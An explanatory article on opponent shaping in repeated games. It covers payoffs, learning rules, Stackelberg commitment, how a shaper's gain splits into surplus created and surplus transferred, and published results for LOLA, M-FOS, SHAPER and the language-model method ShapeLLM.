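# When shaping a learner creates value and when it only transfers it: the role of the game

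## What is shaping a learner, and which games is it studied in?

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Shaping a learner means choosing one's moves in a game for their effect on how another player, who adapts from experience, will play later. Machine-learning researchers call this "opponent shaping", and economists call much the same thing "strategic teaching".

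Two colleagues eat lunch in the same square. Each wants company, but they cannot agree beforehand on where to sit. By habit both sit in the shade, though both would enjoy the sunny side more. One day the first colleague starts sitting on the sunny side every day, and for a few days she eats alone. The second colleague goes by what has worked for him lately, and because the shade no longer brings him company, he eventually crosses over. She is a *shaper*, a player who chooses actions for their effect on how the other will learn. He is a *learner*, a player who adjusts his play based on past payoffs and does not plan to influence anyone.

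Suppose lunch together in the sun is worth 2 points to each of them, lunch together in the shade 1, and lunch alone 0. If he takes five days to join her in the sun, she loses 5 points compared with the old habit. She then gains a point a day, so she breaks even after ten days in total and is ahead from the eleventh. His score is the same as hers, because he also eats alone for five days and then has lunch with her in the sun.

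Now suppose he dislikes the sun, so company there is worth 1 to him and company in the shade is worth 2. Eating alone still brings him nothing, so her persistence still draws him into the sun. This time she gains a point a day and he loses one. She behaves the same way in both stories, so the different outcome comes from his payoffs.

### Payoffs and equilibria

A payoff, as Turocy and von Stengel (2003), in *Game Theory*, define it, is a number that reflects how desirable an outcome is to a player, for whatever reason. A payoff matrix lists the payoffs for every combination of choices. One player picks a row, the other picks a column at the same moment, and the cell where they meet holds the row player's payoff first and the column player's second. The first version of the lunch story looks like this:

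| | Sun | Shade |
|---|---|---|
| **Sun** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Shade** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other does. Here, that means going wherever the other goes. In a Nash equilibrium every player is playing a best response, so nobody gains by changing alone. Sun-sun and shade-shade are both Nash equilibria, which is why the habit of sitting in the shade could last. In a third equilibrium, the players use mixed strategies, which means they choose at random with set probabilities. If each goes to the sun one time in three, the average payoff is 2 × 1/3 in the sun and 1 × 2/3 in the shade, so neither has a reason to change the mix. Each then averages 2/3, less than in either of the other equilibria.

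Schipper (2015), in *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games*, defines a common-interest game as one in which a single pair of payoffs is better for both players than every other pair. In the lunch game, the two players also get equal payoffs in every cell, so they always agree on which outcomes are best, though they can fail to coordinate.

In a repeated game, players play the same matrix game round after round and can see what happened in earlier rounds. A strategy can therefore be a plan, such as "do what the other did last time", instead of a single choice of row or column. A learner needs this repetition because a single round would give it nothing to learn from.

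### Four games with more conflict

Matching pennies is the opposite extreme from the lunch game. Each player shows a coin. The row player wins if the faces match, and the column player wins if they differ.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| **Tails** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

In every cell, the loser would have done better by showing the other face, so there is no equilibrium in fixed choices. In the only equilibrium, both players show heads half the time and average 0. The payoffs in each cell add up to zero, so this is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

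The prisoner's dilemma mixes the two motives.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) names the four payoffs temptation (5), reward (3), punishment (1) and sucker's payoff (0). Any four numbers in that descending order create the same dilemma. Defecting scores higher whatever the other player does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), so mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round, although both players prefer mutual cooperation. Because 3 is more than the average of 5 and 0, two players who take turns defecting do worse than two who always cooperate.

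Repeating the game endlessly adds infinitely many equilibria. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) single out two of them, always defecting and tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Their payoffs are 0, −1, −2 and −3 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0, so in their experiments an average of −1 per round means full cooperation and −2 means full defection.

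The stag hunt comes from a story by Rousseau in which two hunters can catch a stag together, but either can desert the other and catch a hare alone.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Deserting a partner who hunts stag lowers a player's payoff from 4 to 3, and hunting stag alone gives 0 instead of 2, so stag-stag and hare-hare are both equilibria. For games where a lone stag hunter gets 0, *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* (2015) gives the mixed equilibrium as P/(P + R − T), where the letters stand for the same cells as in the prisoner's dilemma. Here that is 2/(2 + 4 − 3) = 2/3. A hunter should go for the stag if they think the other will do so with a probability above 2/3, and for the hare if they think the probability is lower.

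Stag-stag is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, the one every player prefers to the others. Hare-hare is the risk-dominant equilibrium, because hare has the higher average payoff against a partner who is equally likely to choose either action (2.5, compared with 2 for stag). *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* credits John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten with studying this idea thoroughly.

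The risk of trusting a partner varies between published stag hunts. With the payoffs in *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013), a player does better hunting stag only if the chance that the partner will too is above 80%. In *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* (2024), a deserted stag hunter loses 10, and the threshold works out at 11/12, or about 92%. A shaper may therefore be able to coax a learner into hunting stag in one of these games but not in another.

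In chicken two drivers head for each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, use these payoffs:

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **Straight** | +1, −1 | −100, −100 |

In chicken, a driver does best to swerve if the other goes straight, and to go straight if the other swerves. That gives two equilibria, each with a different winner. In the third, each driver independently goes straight one time in a hundred, so they crash once in ten thousand meetings, and each has an average payoff of −0.01. Unlike the stag hunt, chicken has no equilibrium that both players like best, so each has a reason to want to be the one who shapes the other.

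### Two kinds of learner

A shaper needs a learner whose next move depends on the past in some regular way. The *naive learner* is the simplest in the machine-learning literature. Its strategy is a set of numbers θ, for instance the probability of hunting stag, and after each round or batch of rounds it moves them a small step in whatever direction would have raised its own payoff. Foerster and colleagues write the rule, in slightly simpler notation here, as

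$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \delta\,\nabla_{\theta} V(\theta_t, \phi_t),$$

where V is the learner's expected payoff, φ is the other player's strategy, δ is the step size and ∇ stands for the slope of V as θ changes. The slope treats φ as fixed. The rule contains no term for the other player's reaction.

In the stag hunt, the shaper's play determines which way the learner moves. Let p be the probability that the shaper hunts stag and q the probability that the learner does. Stag earns the learner 4p on average and hare earns 3p + 2(1 − p), so the slope of the learner's expected payoff with respect to q is the difference, 3p − 2. If the shaper always hunts stag, the slope is 1, and a learner with a step size of 0.1 goes from q = 0.3 to 0.4, then to 0.5, and so on. If the shaper hunts stag only half the time, the slope is −0.5 and the learner moves towards hare. The slope changes sign at p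 = 2/3, the mixed equilibrium.

The same sum for the prisoner's dilemma is −(1 + p), which is negative for every p, so a naive learner with a single probability of cooperating will learn to defect whatever the shaper does. The shaper can influence the learner only if the learner's strategy can respond to what happened before. Foerster and colleagues therefore give each player five probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. V is then the discounted total payoff over the whole repeated game, and a shaper who rewards cooperation in the next round can make the slope positive.

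The *no-regret learner* comes with a guarantee about results and may follow any of several rules. Suppose that the game lasts T rounds, that action i would have earned r_{i,t} in round t, and that the learner in fact chose action i_t. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, define the learner's regret as

$$\mathrm{Reg} = \max_i \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( r_{i,t} - r_{i_t,t} \right),$$

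the gap between what the best single action would have earned throughout and what the learner did earn. A learner is no-regret if its expected regret grows more slowly than T, written o(T), so that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. This quantity also goes by the name of external regret, which tells it apart from stricter versions, and work on it goes back to James Hannan in 1957.

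For example, suppose that over ten rounds of the stag hunt a shaper hunts stag eight times and hare twice, while the learner always hunts hare. The learner earns 8 × 3 + 2 × 2 = 28. Hunting stag in every round would have earned it 8 × 4 = 32, so its regret is 4. At this rate, its regret would reach 400 after a thousand rounds. A no-regret learner's regret can't keep growing in proportion to the number of rounds, so if the shaper continues this way, the learner must eventually switch to hunting stag.

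Like the naive learner's slope, the comparison takes the other player's moves as given, so it leaves out how the shaper would have played had the learner acted differently. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating earns the learner at least 1 point less than defecting in the same round. A no-regret learner choosing between those two actions can therefore cooperate only in a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero, even against a partner who would have rewarded cooperation generously.

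### Commitment

Shaping has an older relative in the theory of commitment. There one player, the *leader*, fixes a strategy first and cannot go back on it. The other, the *follower*, sees the commitment and plays a best response. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, illustrates the advantage with this game:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

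If both players move at once, the row player does better with Up whatever the column player does, so the column player chooses Left and each gets 1. If the row player can first commit to Down, the column player's best response is Right, and the row player gets 2. She can do better still by committing to play Up with probability 49% and Down with probability 51%. Right remains the best response, and she averages 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. Her payoff approaches 2.5 as the probabilities approach one half. Conitzer points out that merely announcing Down would not work, because she would always want to switch back to Up and the column player knows it.

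The most a leader can earn in this way is the game's *Stackelberg value*, the leader's largest payoff over all pairs of a leader's strategy, possibly random, and a follower's action that is a best response to it. The value is 2 in the lunch game and 4 in the stag hunt, because the follower goes along with the equilibrium the leader prefers. In chicken it is +1, which the leader gets by committing to go straight. In the prisoner's dilemma it is only 1, because the follower defects whatever fixed probability of cooperating the leader commits to. In matching pennies it is 0, the same as the leader's Nash equilibrium payoff, and the two are equal in every two-player zero-sum game.

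The leader's strategy doesn't have to be announced to a learner, which can find its best response from experience. If a shaper plays the leader's strategy in every round, the learner adds to its regret whenever it plays something other than the best response. Deng and colleagues prove a theorem from this by altering the leader's strategy very slightly, so that the intended response beats each of the learner's other actions by a small fixed margin. Each departure from that response then adds at least that margin to the learner's regret. Over T rounds, a no-regret learner's regret grows more slowly than T, so the number of departures must too. The shaper therefore earns at least (V − ε)T − o(T), where V is the Stackelberg value and ε > 0 is as small as the shaper likes, whichever no-regret algorithm the learner uses.

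The proof assumes that the learner has no weakly dominated action, meaning one that some alternative always matches or beats. The prisoner's dilemma violates this assumption, but the result there is clear without a theorem. The learner will defect in nearly every round, and a shaper who also defects earns close to 1.

Patience matters because the learner takes time to adapt, and the shaper may earn little in the meantime. Schipper gives an example from a textbook model in which two firms, Rowena and Colin, choose how much to produce. At the only equilibrium, each earns 13. Rowena has another action that gives her a lower payoff whatever Colin does, so she seems to have no reason to play it. But if she plays it in every round, Colin's best response changes and she earns 15. Colin's learning rule uses his own payoffs and Rowena's past moves but not her payoffs, so he cannot tell whether she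 likes this action or is playing it to teach him. Schipper considers rules of this kind that reach equilibrium in every game that has an equilibrium in which nobody randomizes. He proves that a teacher facing such a rule can secure at least the Stackelberg leader's payoff on average over all such games. He finds an exception among common-interest games, where nobody gains by teaching if the learner's rule already leads to the outcome both players like best.

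The idea of the leader comes from Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 described a firm that sets its output before its rivals do. Thomas Schelling applied commitment to bargaining and threats in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In 1989 Drew Fudenberg and David Levine showed that a sufficiently patient player could get close to the leader's payoff without binding commitment, by building a reputation among a succession of short-lived opponents who were unsure what kind of player they faced. Foerster and colleagues introduced learning-aware agents in 2018 with a method called LOLA, which extends the naive learner's rule with a term for the effect of the agent's strategy on the opponent's next learning step. As far as they knew, it was the first method in multi-agent reinforcement learning designed to shape other agents' learning.

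### Pareto gain and total surplus

In Schipper's example, Rowena's teaching earns her 2 extra points but lowers Colin's payoff from 13 to 7. Economists have two ways of judging such a change. A *Pareto gain* makes at least one player better off and none worse off. The move from shade to sun in the first lunch story is a Pareto gain, but Rowena's teaching is not, because it leaves Colin worse off. *Total surplus* is the sum of the players' payoffs, which here falls from 26 to 22.

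The two measures can disagree. In the prisoner's dilemma, when one of two defecting players switches to cooperation, total surplus rises from 2 to 5, but that player's payoff falls from 1 to 0. In chicken, when one of two swerving drivers goes straight instead, he gains one point, the other driver loses one, and the total stays at 0. The total changes only if they crash.

Total surplus also requires payoffs to be comparable between players, because adding them up makes sense only if a point is worth the same to both. Doubling every payoff of the column player in any of these games leaves the best responses, equilibria and Pareto gains unchanged, but it changes the sums and may turn a loss in total into an increase. The prisoner's dilemma itself needs no comparison between players, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, because its conditions compare each player's payoffs only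 with that player's other payoffs. Foerster and colleagues add up their agents' rewards and call the sum one measure of social welfare.

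## How can a shaper's gain be split into surplus created and surplus taken?

Let dS be the change in the shaper's payoff from a baseline, such as the outcome two naive learners would reach together. Let dL be the change in the learner's payoff from the same baseline, and dW = dS + dL the change in total surplus. All three are averages per round after the learner has settled. Before that, the signs can differ. In the first lunch story, both colleagues are 5 points down on the fifth day but ahead from the eleventh.

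Hutter (2020) observes in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* that two naive learners in a prisoner's dilemma end up defecting against each other even when they meet repeatedly, so the baseline payoff is 1 each. Suppose a shaper has brought the learner to cooperate in every round while she cooperates in only 20% of them. The shaper averages 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.6, and the learner averages 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6. Relative to the baseline, dS = 3.6, dL = −0.4 and dW = 3.2. Of her 3.6-point gain, 0.4 is surplus taken, or transfer, because it came out of his payoff, and 3.2 is surplus created, because it did not exist at the baseline.

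The learner could get at least 1 by always defecting, so one who adjusts well would not stay at 0.6. A naive learner may still end up in such a position. In the experiments of Lu and colleagues, a naive learner lost 0.16 per round while the shaper gained 1.47, both compared with what two naive learners get when they play each other.

If the shaper cooperates with some other probability c, she averages 5 − 2c and he averages 3c. The changes from mutual defection are dS = 4 − 2c, dL = 3c − 1 and dW = 3 + c. The total rises whatever c is, because the learner's cooperation always adds to it. But he is worse off if she cooperates less than a third of the time. The extortion strategies known from the repeated game keep her cooperating more often than that, so the learner still gains a little by cooperating.

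### Four ways for a shaper to gain

| | Outcome | Baseline | dS | dL | dW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual gain | Prisoner's dilemma: both cooperate | Both defect | +2 | +2 | +4 |
| Pure transfer | Chicken: shaper goes straight, learner swerves | Both swerve | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Creation with transfer | Prisoner's dilemma: learner always cooperates, shaper 20% of the time | Both defect | +3.6 | −0.4 | +3.2 |
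| Wasteful transfer | Schipper's two firms: Rowena teaches Colin | Equilibrium without teaching | +2 | −6 | −4 |

A change that leaves the learner exactly where he was counts as a mutual gain too, since it is a Pareto gain. In the other cases the transfer is the smaller of the shaper's gain and the learner's loss. Rowena's whole gain is therefore transfer, and the other 4 points that Colin loses go to neither firm. (They may not vanish altogether. dW covers only the two players, and a market also has customers.)

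Reasonable measures disagree when shaping both creates and transfers surplus. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) distinguishes utilitarian welfare, the sum of the payoffs, from egalitarian welfare, the smallest payoff. In the example above, shaping raises utilitarian welfare from 2 to 5.2 but lowers egalitarian welfare from 1 to 0.6.

### The shared and opposed parts of a game

The same accounting applies to a whole payoff matrix. Let A hold the shaper's payoffs and B the learner's. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, write any two-player game as the sum of two others:

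$$(A, B) = \left(\tfrac{A+B}{2},\ \tfrac{A+B}{2}\right) + \left(\tfrac{A-B}{2},\ \tfrac{B-A}{2}\right).$$

A two-player game with payoffs A and B can be split into a shared part, X = (A + B)/2, and an opposed part, Y = (A − B)/2. In the shared part, both players always receive the same payoff, so their interests coincide. The opposed part is zero-sum. *Cooperative Equilibrium* (2014) writes the original payoffs as A = X + Y and B = X − Y. Adding these two equations determines X and subtracting them determines Y, so the split is unique.

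For three of the games from the previous section, with the shaper's move named first, the parts are:

| Moves | Prisoner's dilemma: X, Y | Stag hunt: X, Y | Chicken: X, Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate / hunt stag / swerve | 3, 0 | 4, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Shaper does so, learner does not | 2.5, −2.5 | 1.5, −1.5 | 0, −1 |
| Learner does so, shaper does not | 2.5, +2.5 | 1.5, +1.5 | 0, +1 |
| Neither does | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | −100, 0 |

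The changes from a baseline are dS = dX + dY, dL = dX − dY and dW = 2dX. The learner loses exactly when the opposed part, Y, rises by more than the shared part, X. In the prisoner's dilemma example, X rises from 1 to 2.6 and Y from 0 to 2, so dX = 1.6 and dY = 2. Splitting the 3.2 created evenly would have given each player 1.6. The shaper took the learner's 1.6 as well as 0.4 of the learner's baseline payoff.

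In a zero-sum game B = −A, so X is 0 in every cell and dW is 0 however the learner adapts. Every point the shaper gains is a transfer from the learner. If the two players have identical payoffs, as in the first lunch game, Y is 0 everywhere and dS = dL, so the learner gains exactly as much as the shaper. In such games, the sum of payoffs, each player's payoff and the Pareto ranking all have the same maximum. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* explains that it is still difficult to get separate agents to settle on the same optimum when there are several. The stag hunt meets Schipper's looser definition of common interest, since one outcome is best for both players, but Y is not 0 in the two cells where the hunters choose differently.

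In Chicken, the two drivers' payoffs sum to zero in three of the four cells and to -200 in the fourth, where they crash. So whatever a shaper does, dW is 200 times the resulting fall in the probability of a crash.

Kalai and Kalai devised the split for an arbitrator, in games where players can pay each other. Two hot-dog sellers choose between an airport, where 40 people will buy, and a beach, where 100 will. If they choose the same place, they share its customers equally. The first earns \$1 per hot dog and the second \$2. The beach is better for each seller whatever the other does, so both go there and earn \$50 and \$100. If the second seller could get the first to move to the airport, they would earn \$40 and \$200. That would be creation with transfer, since the move creates \$90 and takes \$10 from the first seller. If the second seller instead pays the first \$55 to move, each gains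 \$45, half of the created surplus. The payment exactly cancels the change in the opposed part.

A learner who adjusts to past payoffs signs no such contract, so play may not reach a surplus that both players could share by agreement. In *An Index of Competitiveness and Cooperativeness for Normal-Form Games*, Demuynck, Seel and Tran (2022) measure how far a game's payoffs are opposed. They subtract each player's average payoff over all the cells, then compute what share of the remaining squared payoffs comes from the opposed part. The index is 0 for pure common interest and 1 for a zero-sum game. The hot-dog game scores 0.514. The paper also constructs two games that score 0 and 0.997, and for which Kalai and Kalai's arbitrator would hand out the same \$95 and \$145. With side payments, all three games are worth the same to the players, but without them the one scoring 0.997 is almost pure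 conflict.

The same formula, however, gives about 0.85 for the prisoner's dilemma, 0.51 for the stag hunt and 0.0003 for chicken. Chicken looks like a game of nearly perfect common interest because the crash payoffs are so low that they dominate the index. But dS and dL depend on which cells the players move between, so if the shaper never comes near a crash, the players' interests are not so closely aligned.

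### Rescaling one player's payoffs

Multiplying one player's payoffs by a positive number changes total surplus but no best response, so how people play a game does not reveal how much one player's point is worth in the other player's points. *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets* (Tewolde, 2021) proves a converse. Among transformations that work on each player and each strategy separately, the only ones that preserve the equilibria of every game multiply a player's payoffs by a positive number and add a constant.

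Suppose one of the learner's points counts for k of the shaper's. In the prisoner's dilemma example, dL becomes −0.4k and dW becomes 3.6 − 0.4k. The total rises by 2.8 at k = 2, stays level at k = 9 and falls by 0.4 at k = 10, so the same play counts as creation with transfer, pure transfer and wasteful transfer respectively. But dS is positive and dL negative at every k, so the learner always loses. Mutual cooperation likewise remains a gain for both players, since it brings the shaper 2 and the learner 2k.

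The split into shared and opposed parts also depends on the scale of each player's payoffs. If the learner's payoffs in matching pennies double, the cells that gave the shaper +1 and the learner −1 now give them +1 and −2. Those cells then have a shared part of −0.5, although neither player has any reason to play differently. With or without the doubling, no outcome is a Pareto improvement over any other.

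Some measures of welfare avoid the problem. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) studies the price of anarchy, which compares welfare at equilibrium with the best attainable welfare. In its example, multiplying one player's payoffs by a constant changes the price of anarchy if welfare is the sum of payoffs, but not if welfare is their product. The product can't be used to divide a gain into surplus created and surplus taken, however, because that requires a common unit for the two players' payoffs. Money can be that unit in the hot-dog game, at least if a dollar matters equally to both sellers. In a symmetric matrix game, the usual convention is k = 1 because the players could swap roles without changing the game, but this is still an assumption.

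Another kind of change to the payoffs can reverse even the Pareto comparison between outcomes. Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2016), in *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games*, call two games strategically equivalent if each player's payoff differences between their own actions are the same in both. If we subtract 4 from each player's payoff in the prisoner's dilemma whenever the other player cooperates, mutual cooperation gives each player −1, mutual defection still gives each 1, a lone defector gets 1, and a lone cooperator gets 0. Defecting still beats cooperating by 2 against a cooperator and by 1 against a defector, so a naive learner with a single probability of cooperating follows the same path in both games. But moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation now lowers each player's payoff by 2 instead of raising it by 2.

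Hwang and Rey-Bellet give an example from economics. A standard market in which three or more firms choose how much to produce is strategically equivalent to both a common-interest game and a zero-sum game. A shaper can therefore know exactly how a learner will respond in a single round without knowing whether the response will help or hurt the shaper, because that depends on the level of the shaper's payoff for each combination of actions.

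### The choice of baseline

In the prisoner's dilemma, the obvious baselines agree. Mutual defection is the single-round equilibrium and the usual result for two naive learners, and its payoff is what each player can guarantee alone. In chicken, these baselines differ. If a shaper goes straight and gets the learner to swerve, the shaper receives +1 and the learner −1.

| Baseline | Its payoffs | dS | dL | dW |
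|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium where the learner goes straight | −1, +1 | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| Mixed equilibrium | −0.01, −0.01 | +1.01 | −0.99 | +0.02 |
| Equilibrium where the shaper goes straight | +1, −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| What each player can guarantee alone | −1, −1 | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| A certain crash | −100, −100 | +101 | +99 | +200 |

Compared with the first baseline, her gain is a pure transfer from him. Compared with the mixed equilibrium, shaping creates a little surplus, because it prevents the crash that would otherwise happen once in ten thousand meetings, but nearly all of her gain still comes at his expense. If the two would have reached her favourite equilibrium anyway, shaping has achieved nothing.

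The last two rows make the shaper look like a benefactor, so both are poor baselines. A driver can guarantee himself −1 by swerving, and a learner who plays a best response never gets less than his guarantee, so comparing his payoff with −1 can never show a loss. The crash is a poor baseline because the shaper can introduce it herself by threatening it. Kalai and Kalai quote a distinction that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten drew in 1972 between bargaining with fixed threats, where the situation determines what happens if talks fail, and bargaining with variable threats, where the players choose it. If a shaper's threat sets the baseline, almost any concession from the learner will count as a mutual gain.

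Comparing the shaper with a naive learner in her place avoids this, because only her way of playing changes. In chicken, the comparison also requires deciding how to weight the learners' starting points, because these determine which of two naive learners ends up winning. When the other driver goes straight with probability s, going straight earns a learner 1 − 100s more than swerving, so he goes straight more often if s is below 1% and less often if it is above. A small difference between two naive learners therefore grows until one always goes straight and the other always swerves. If the starting points are random and neither learner is favoured, each averages 0, which is also what Lu and colleagues measured. Compared with that average, the shaper gains 1 and the learner loses 1. The learner's loss is an average too, since he loses 2 in the half of cases where he would have won and nothing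 in the half where he would have swerved anyway.

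## What happens when the same shaping methods are run on different games?

Researchers have run a few shaping methods on several games and compared each result with a match between two naive learners, so dS, dL and dW can be calculated from the published scores. LOLA looks one learning step ahead, and M-FOS a hundred. ShapeLLM applies the idea behind M-FOS to language models.

### LOLA

LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) adds one term to the naive learner's rule. As before, θ and φ are the learner's and the shaper's strategies, V_L and V_S are their expected payoffs, and δ and η are their step sizes. The learner's next naive step, Δθ, is δ times the slope of V_L with respect to θ.

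A naive learner in the shaper's place would change φ to raise V_S(θ, φ). A LOLA agent changes φ to raise V_S(θ + Δθ, φ), its payoff after the learner has taken that step. If the step is small, this payoff is roughly V_S(θ, φ) plus Δθ times the slope of V_S in θ. Foerster and colleagues differentiate this sum with respect to φ, holding the slope of V_S in θ fixed, and obtain

$$\phi_{t+1} = \phi_t + \eta\,\nabla_{\phi} V_S + \eta\,\delta\,(\nabla_{\theta} V_S)^{T}\,\nabla_{\phi}\nabla_{\theta} V_L.$$

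The last term is the product of the shaper's gain from a shift in the learner's strategy and the effect of the shaper's strategy on the learner's next step.

In a stag hunt with payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 0, suppose both players hunt stag half the time and both step sizes are 0.1. A naive learner in the shaper's place moves towards hare, because the slope of its expected payoff with respect to its own probability of hunting stag is −0.5. A LOLA agent also accounts for its effect on the learner's next update. The LOLA agent's payoff rises with the learner's probability of hunting stag at a rate of 3 × 0.5 + 1 = 2.5, and the learner's slope rises with the LOLA agent's probability at a rate of 3. This adds 0.1 × 2.5 × 3 = 0.75 to the LOLA agent's slope, making it +0.25, so the agent moves towards stag.

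Meanwhile, the learner is moving towards hare, because its own slope is still −0.5. After three steps the LOLA agent hunts stag with probability 0.54 and the learner with probability 0.37. The LOLA agent's slope then turns negative too, and both players end up hunting hare. A shaper that looked further ahead would hunt stag every time, which would raise the learner's probability of hunting stag from 0.5 to 1 in five steps. LOLA does not find this plan because it accounts for only the learner's next step. It also needs to know the learner's payoffs and learning rule, and must either know the learner's strategy or estimate it from past play.

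### M-FOS

Lu and colleagues designed M-FOS, or Model-Free Opponent Shaping, to look further ahead without a formula for the learner's rule. It treats a whole run of learning as one long game, in which each move is the choice of a strategy for the next repeated game. In the matrix games, training works like this:

1. Both players start with random strategies.
2. The shaper's neural network takes in the strategies that both players used last and outputs the shaper's next strategy.
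3. The two strategies play a repeated game, and the learner takes one gradient step on its own payoff.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat 100 times, and the shaper's payoffs are added up.
5. An optimisation algorithm adjusts the network to raise that sum, and training continues with a new learner.

The network learns by trial and error how learners react. For the fifth step, Lu and colleagues tried both PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement-learning method that keeps each change to a policy small, and a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to many networks and keeps the best. They ran each experiment ten times and reported the better algorithm in their main results.

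In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained shaper plays tit-for-tat until the learner cooperates often enough. It then alternates between outright defection and a strategy that still rewards cooperation but gives the shaper most of the benefit, so the learner's behavior keeps oscillating.

### SHAPER and ShapeLLM

For games too large to describe by a few probabilities, M-FOS needs one network to play and another to steer it. Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, combined the two in a single network called SHAPER, whose memory carries over from one episode to the next. SHAPER uses its memory of the current episode to reward or punish what the learner has just done, and its memory of earlier episodes to track how the learner is changing.

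*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) introduces ShapeLLM, a method that puts both kinds of memory into a written prompt. Both players start as copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open language model from Google with about two billion parameters. The prompt gives the payoffs and the result of the last round, and the model replies with one letter, such as C or D. Any other reply brings a penalty. The shaper's prompt also contains a running count of how often each result has occurred.

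In each training trial, the two models play five games in parallel, each with five episodes of 20 rounds. The learner updates after every episode to raise its payoff in that episode. The shaper updates once, after all five episodes, to raise its total payoff over the trial, so its training rewards it for steering the learner's updates.

The running count alone does not explain the results. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one of two naive learners a similar count, reset after every episode, both players still defected in the prisoner's dilemma and averaged about 0 in matching pennies.

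### Results against a naive learner

LOLA, M-FOS and SHAPER used a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 0, −1, −2 and −3, and ShapeLLM used one with 4, 3, 1 and 0. Lu and colleagues used the chicken game described earlier, where each driver loses 100 in a crash. In ShapeLLM's version, each driver gets 2 if both swerve and loses 5 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. ShapeLLM's stag hunt gives each player 4 if both hunt stag and 1 if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunter gets 0.

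Each pair of scores in the table lists the shaper's score first. Scores are averages per round, except in the Coin Game and the grid-world prisoner's dilemma, where they are totals over many steps. Because the payoff scales differ, rows can be compared by sign but often not by size.

| Game | Shaper | Source | Scores | Two naive learners | dS | dL | dW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | LOLA | Foerster and colleagues | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.99 each | +0.71 | +0.45 | +1.16 |
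| | LOLA | Lu and colleagues | −1.30, −1.52 | −1.98 each | +0.68 | +0.46 | +1.14 |
| | M-FOS, PPO | Lu and colleagues | −0.51, −2.14 | −1.98 each | +1.47 | −0.16 | +1.31 |
| | M-FOS, genetic algorithm | Lu and colleagues | −0.745, −1.69 | −1.98 each | +1.24 | +0.29 | +1.53 |
| | M-FOS | Khan and colleagues | −0.6, −2.3 | −2.0 each | +1.4 | −0.3 | +1.1 |
| | SHAPER | Khan and colleagues | −0.1, −2.8 | −2.0 each | +1.9 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
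| | ShapeLLM | Garcia Segura and colleagues | 3.96, 0.10 | 1.00 each | +2.96 | −0.90 | +2.06 |
| Altered prisoner's dilemma | ShapeLLM | Garcia Segura and colleagues | 5.88, 2.86 | 1.00 each | +4.88 | +1.86 | +6.74 |
| Grid-world prisoner's dilemma | SHAPER | Khan and colleagues | 22.44, 21.49 | 5.56 each | +16.88 | +15.93 | +32.81 |
| | M-FOS | Khan and colleagues | 15.49, 23.88 | 5.56 each | +9.93 | +18.32 | +28.25 |
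| Coin Game | M-FOS | Lu and colleagues | 44.26, −24.62 | 4.25 each | +40.01 | −28.87 | +11.14 |
| | M-FOS | Khan and colleagues | 3.13, 2.27 | 0.47, 0.26 | +2.66 | +2.01 | +4.67 |
| | SHAPER | Khan and colleagues | 4.63, −3.35 | 0.47, 0.26 | +4.16 | −3.61 | +0.55 |
| Matching pennies | LOLA | Lu and colleagues | 0.02, −0.02 | 0 each | +0.02 | −0.02 | 0 |
| | M-FOS | Lu and colleagues | 0.20, −0.20 | 0 each | +0.20 | −0.20 | 0 |
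| | SHAPER | Khan and colleagues | 0.9, −0.9 | 0 each | +0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |
| | ShapeLLM | Garcia Segura and colleagues | 0.99, −0.99 | −0.03, 0.03 | +1.02 | −1.02 | 0 |
| Chicken | LOLA | Lu and colleagues | 0.94, −0.97 | 0 each | +0.94 | −0.97 | −0.03 |
| | M-FOS | Lu and colleagues | 0.97, −1.03 | 0 each | +0.97 | −1.03 | −0.06 |
| | ShapeLLM | Garcia Segura and colleagues | 2.98, 1.01 | 2.00 each | +0.98 | −0.99 | −0.01 |
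| Stag hunt | ShapeLLM | Garcia Segura and colleagues | 3.96, 3.96 | 1.30 each | +2.66 | +2.66 | +5.32 |

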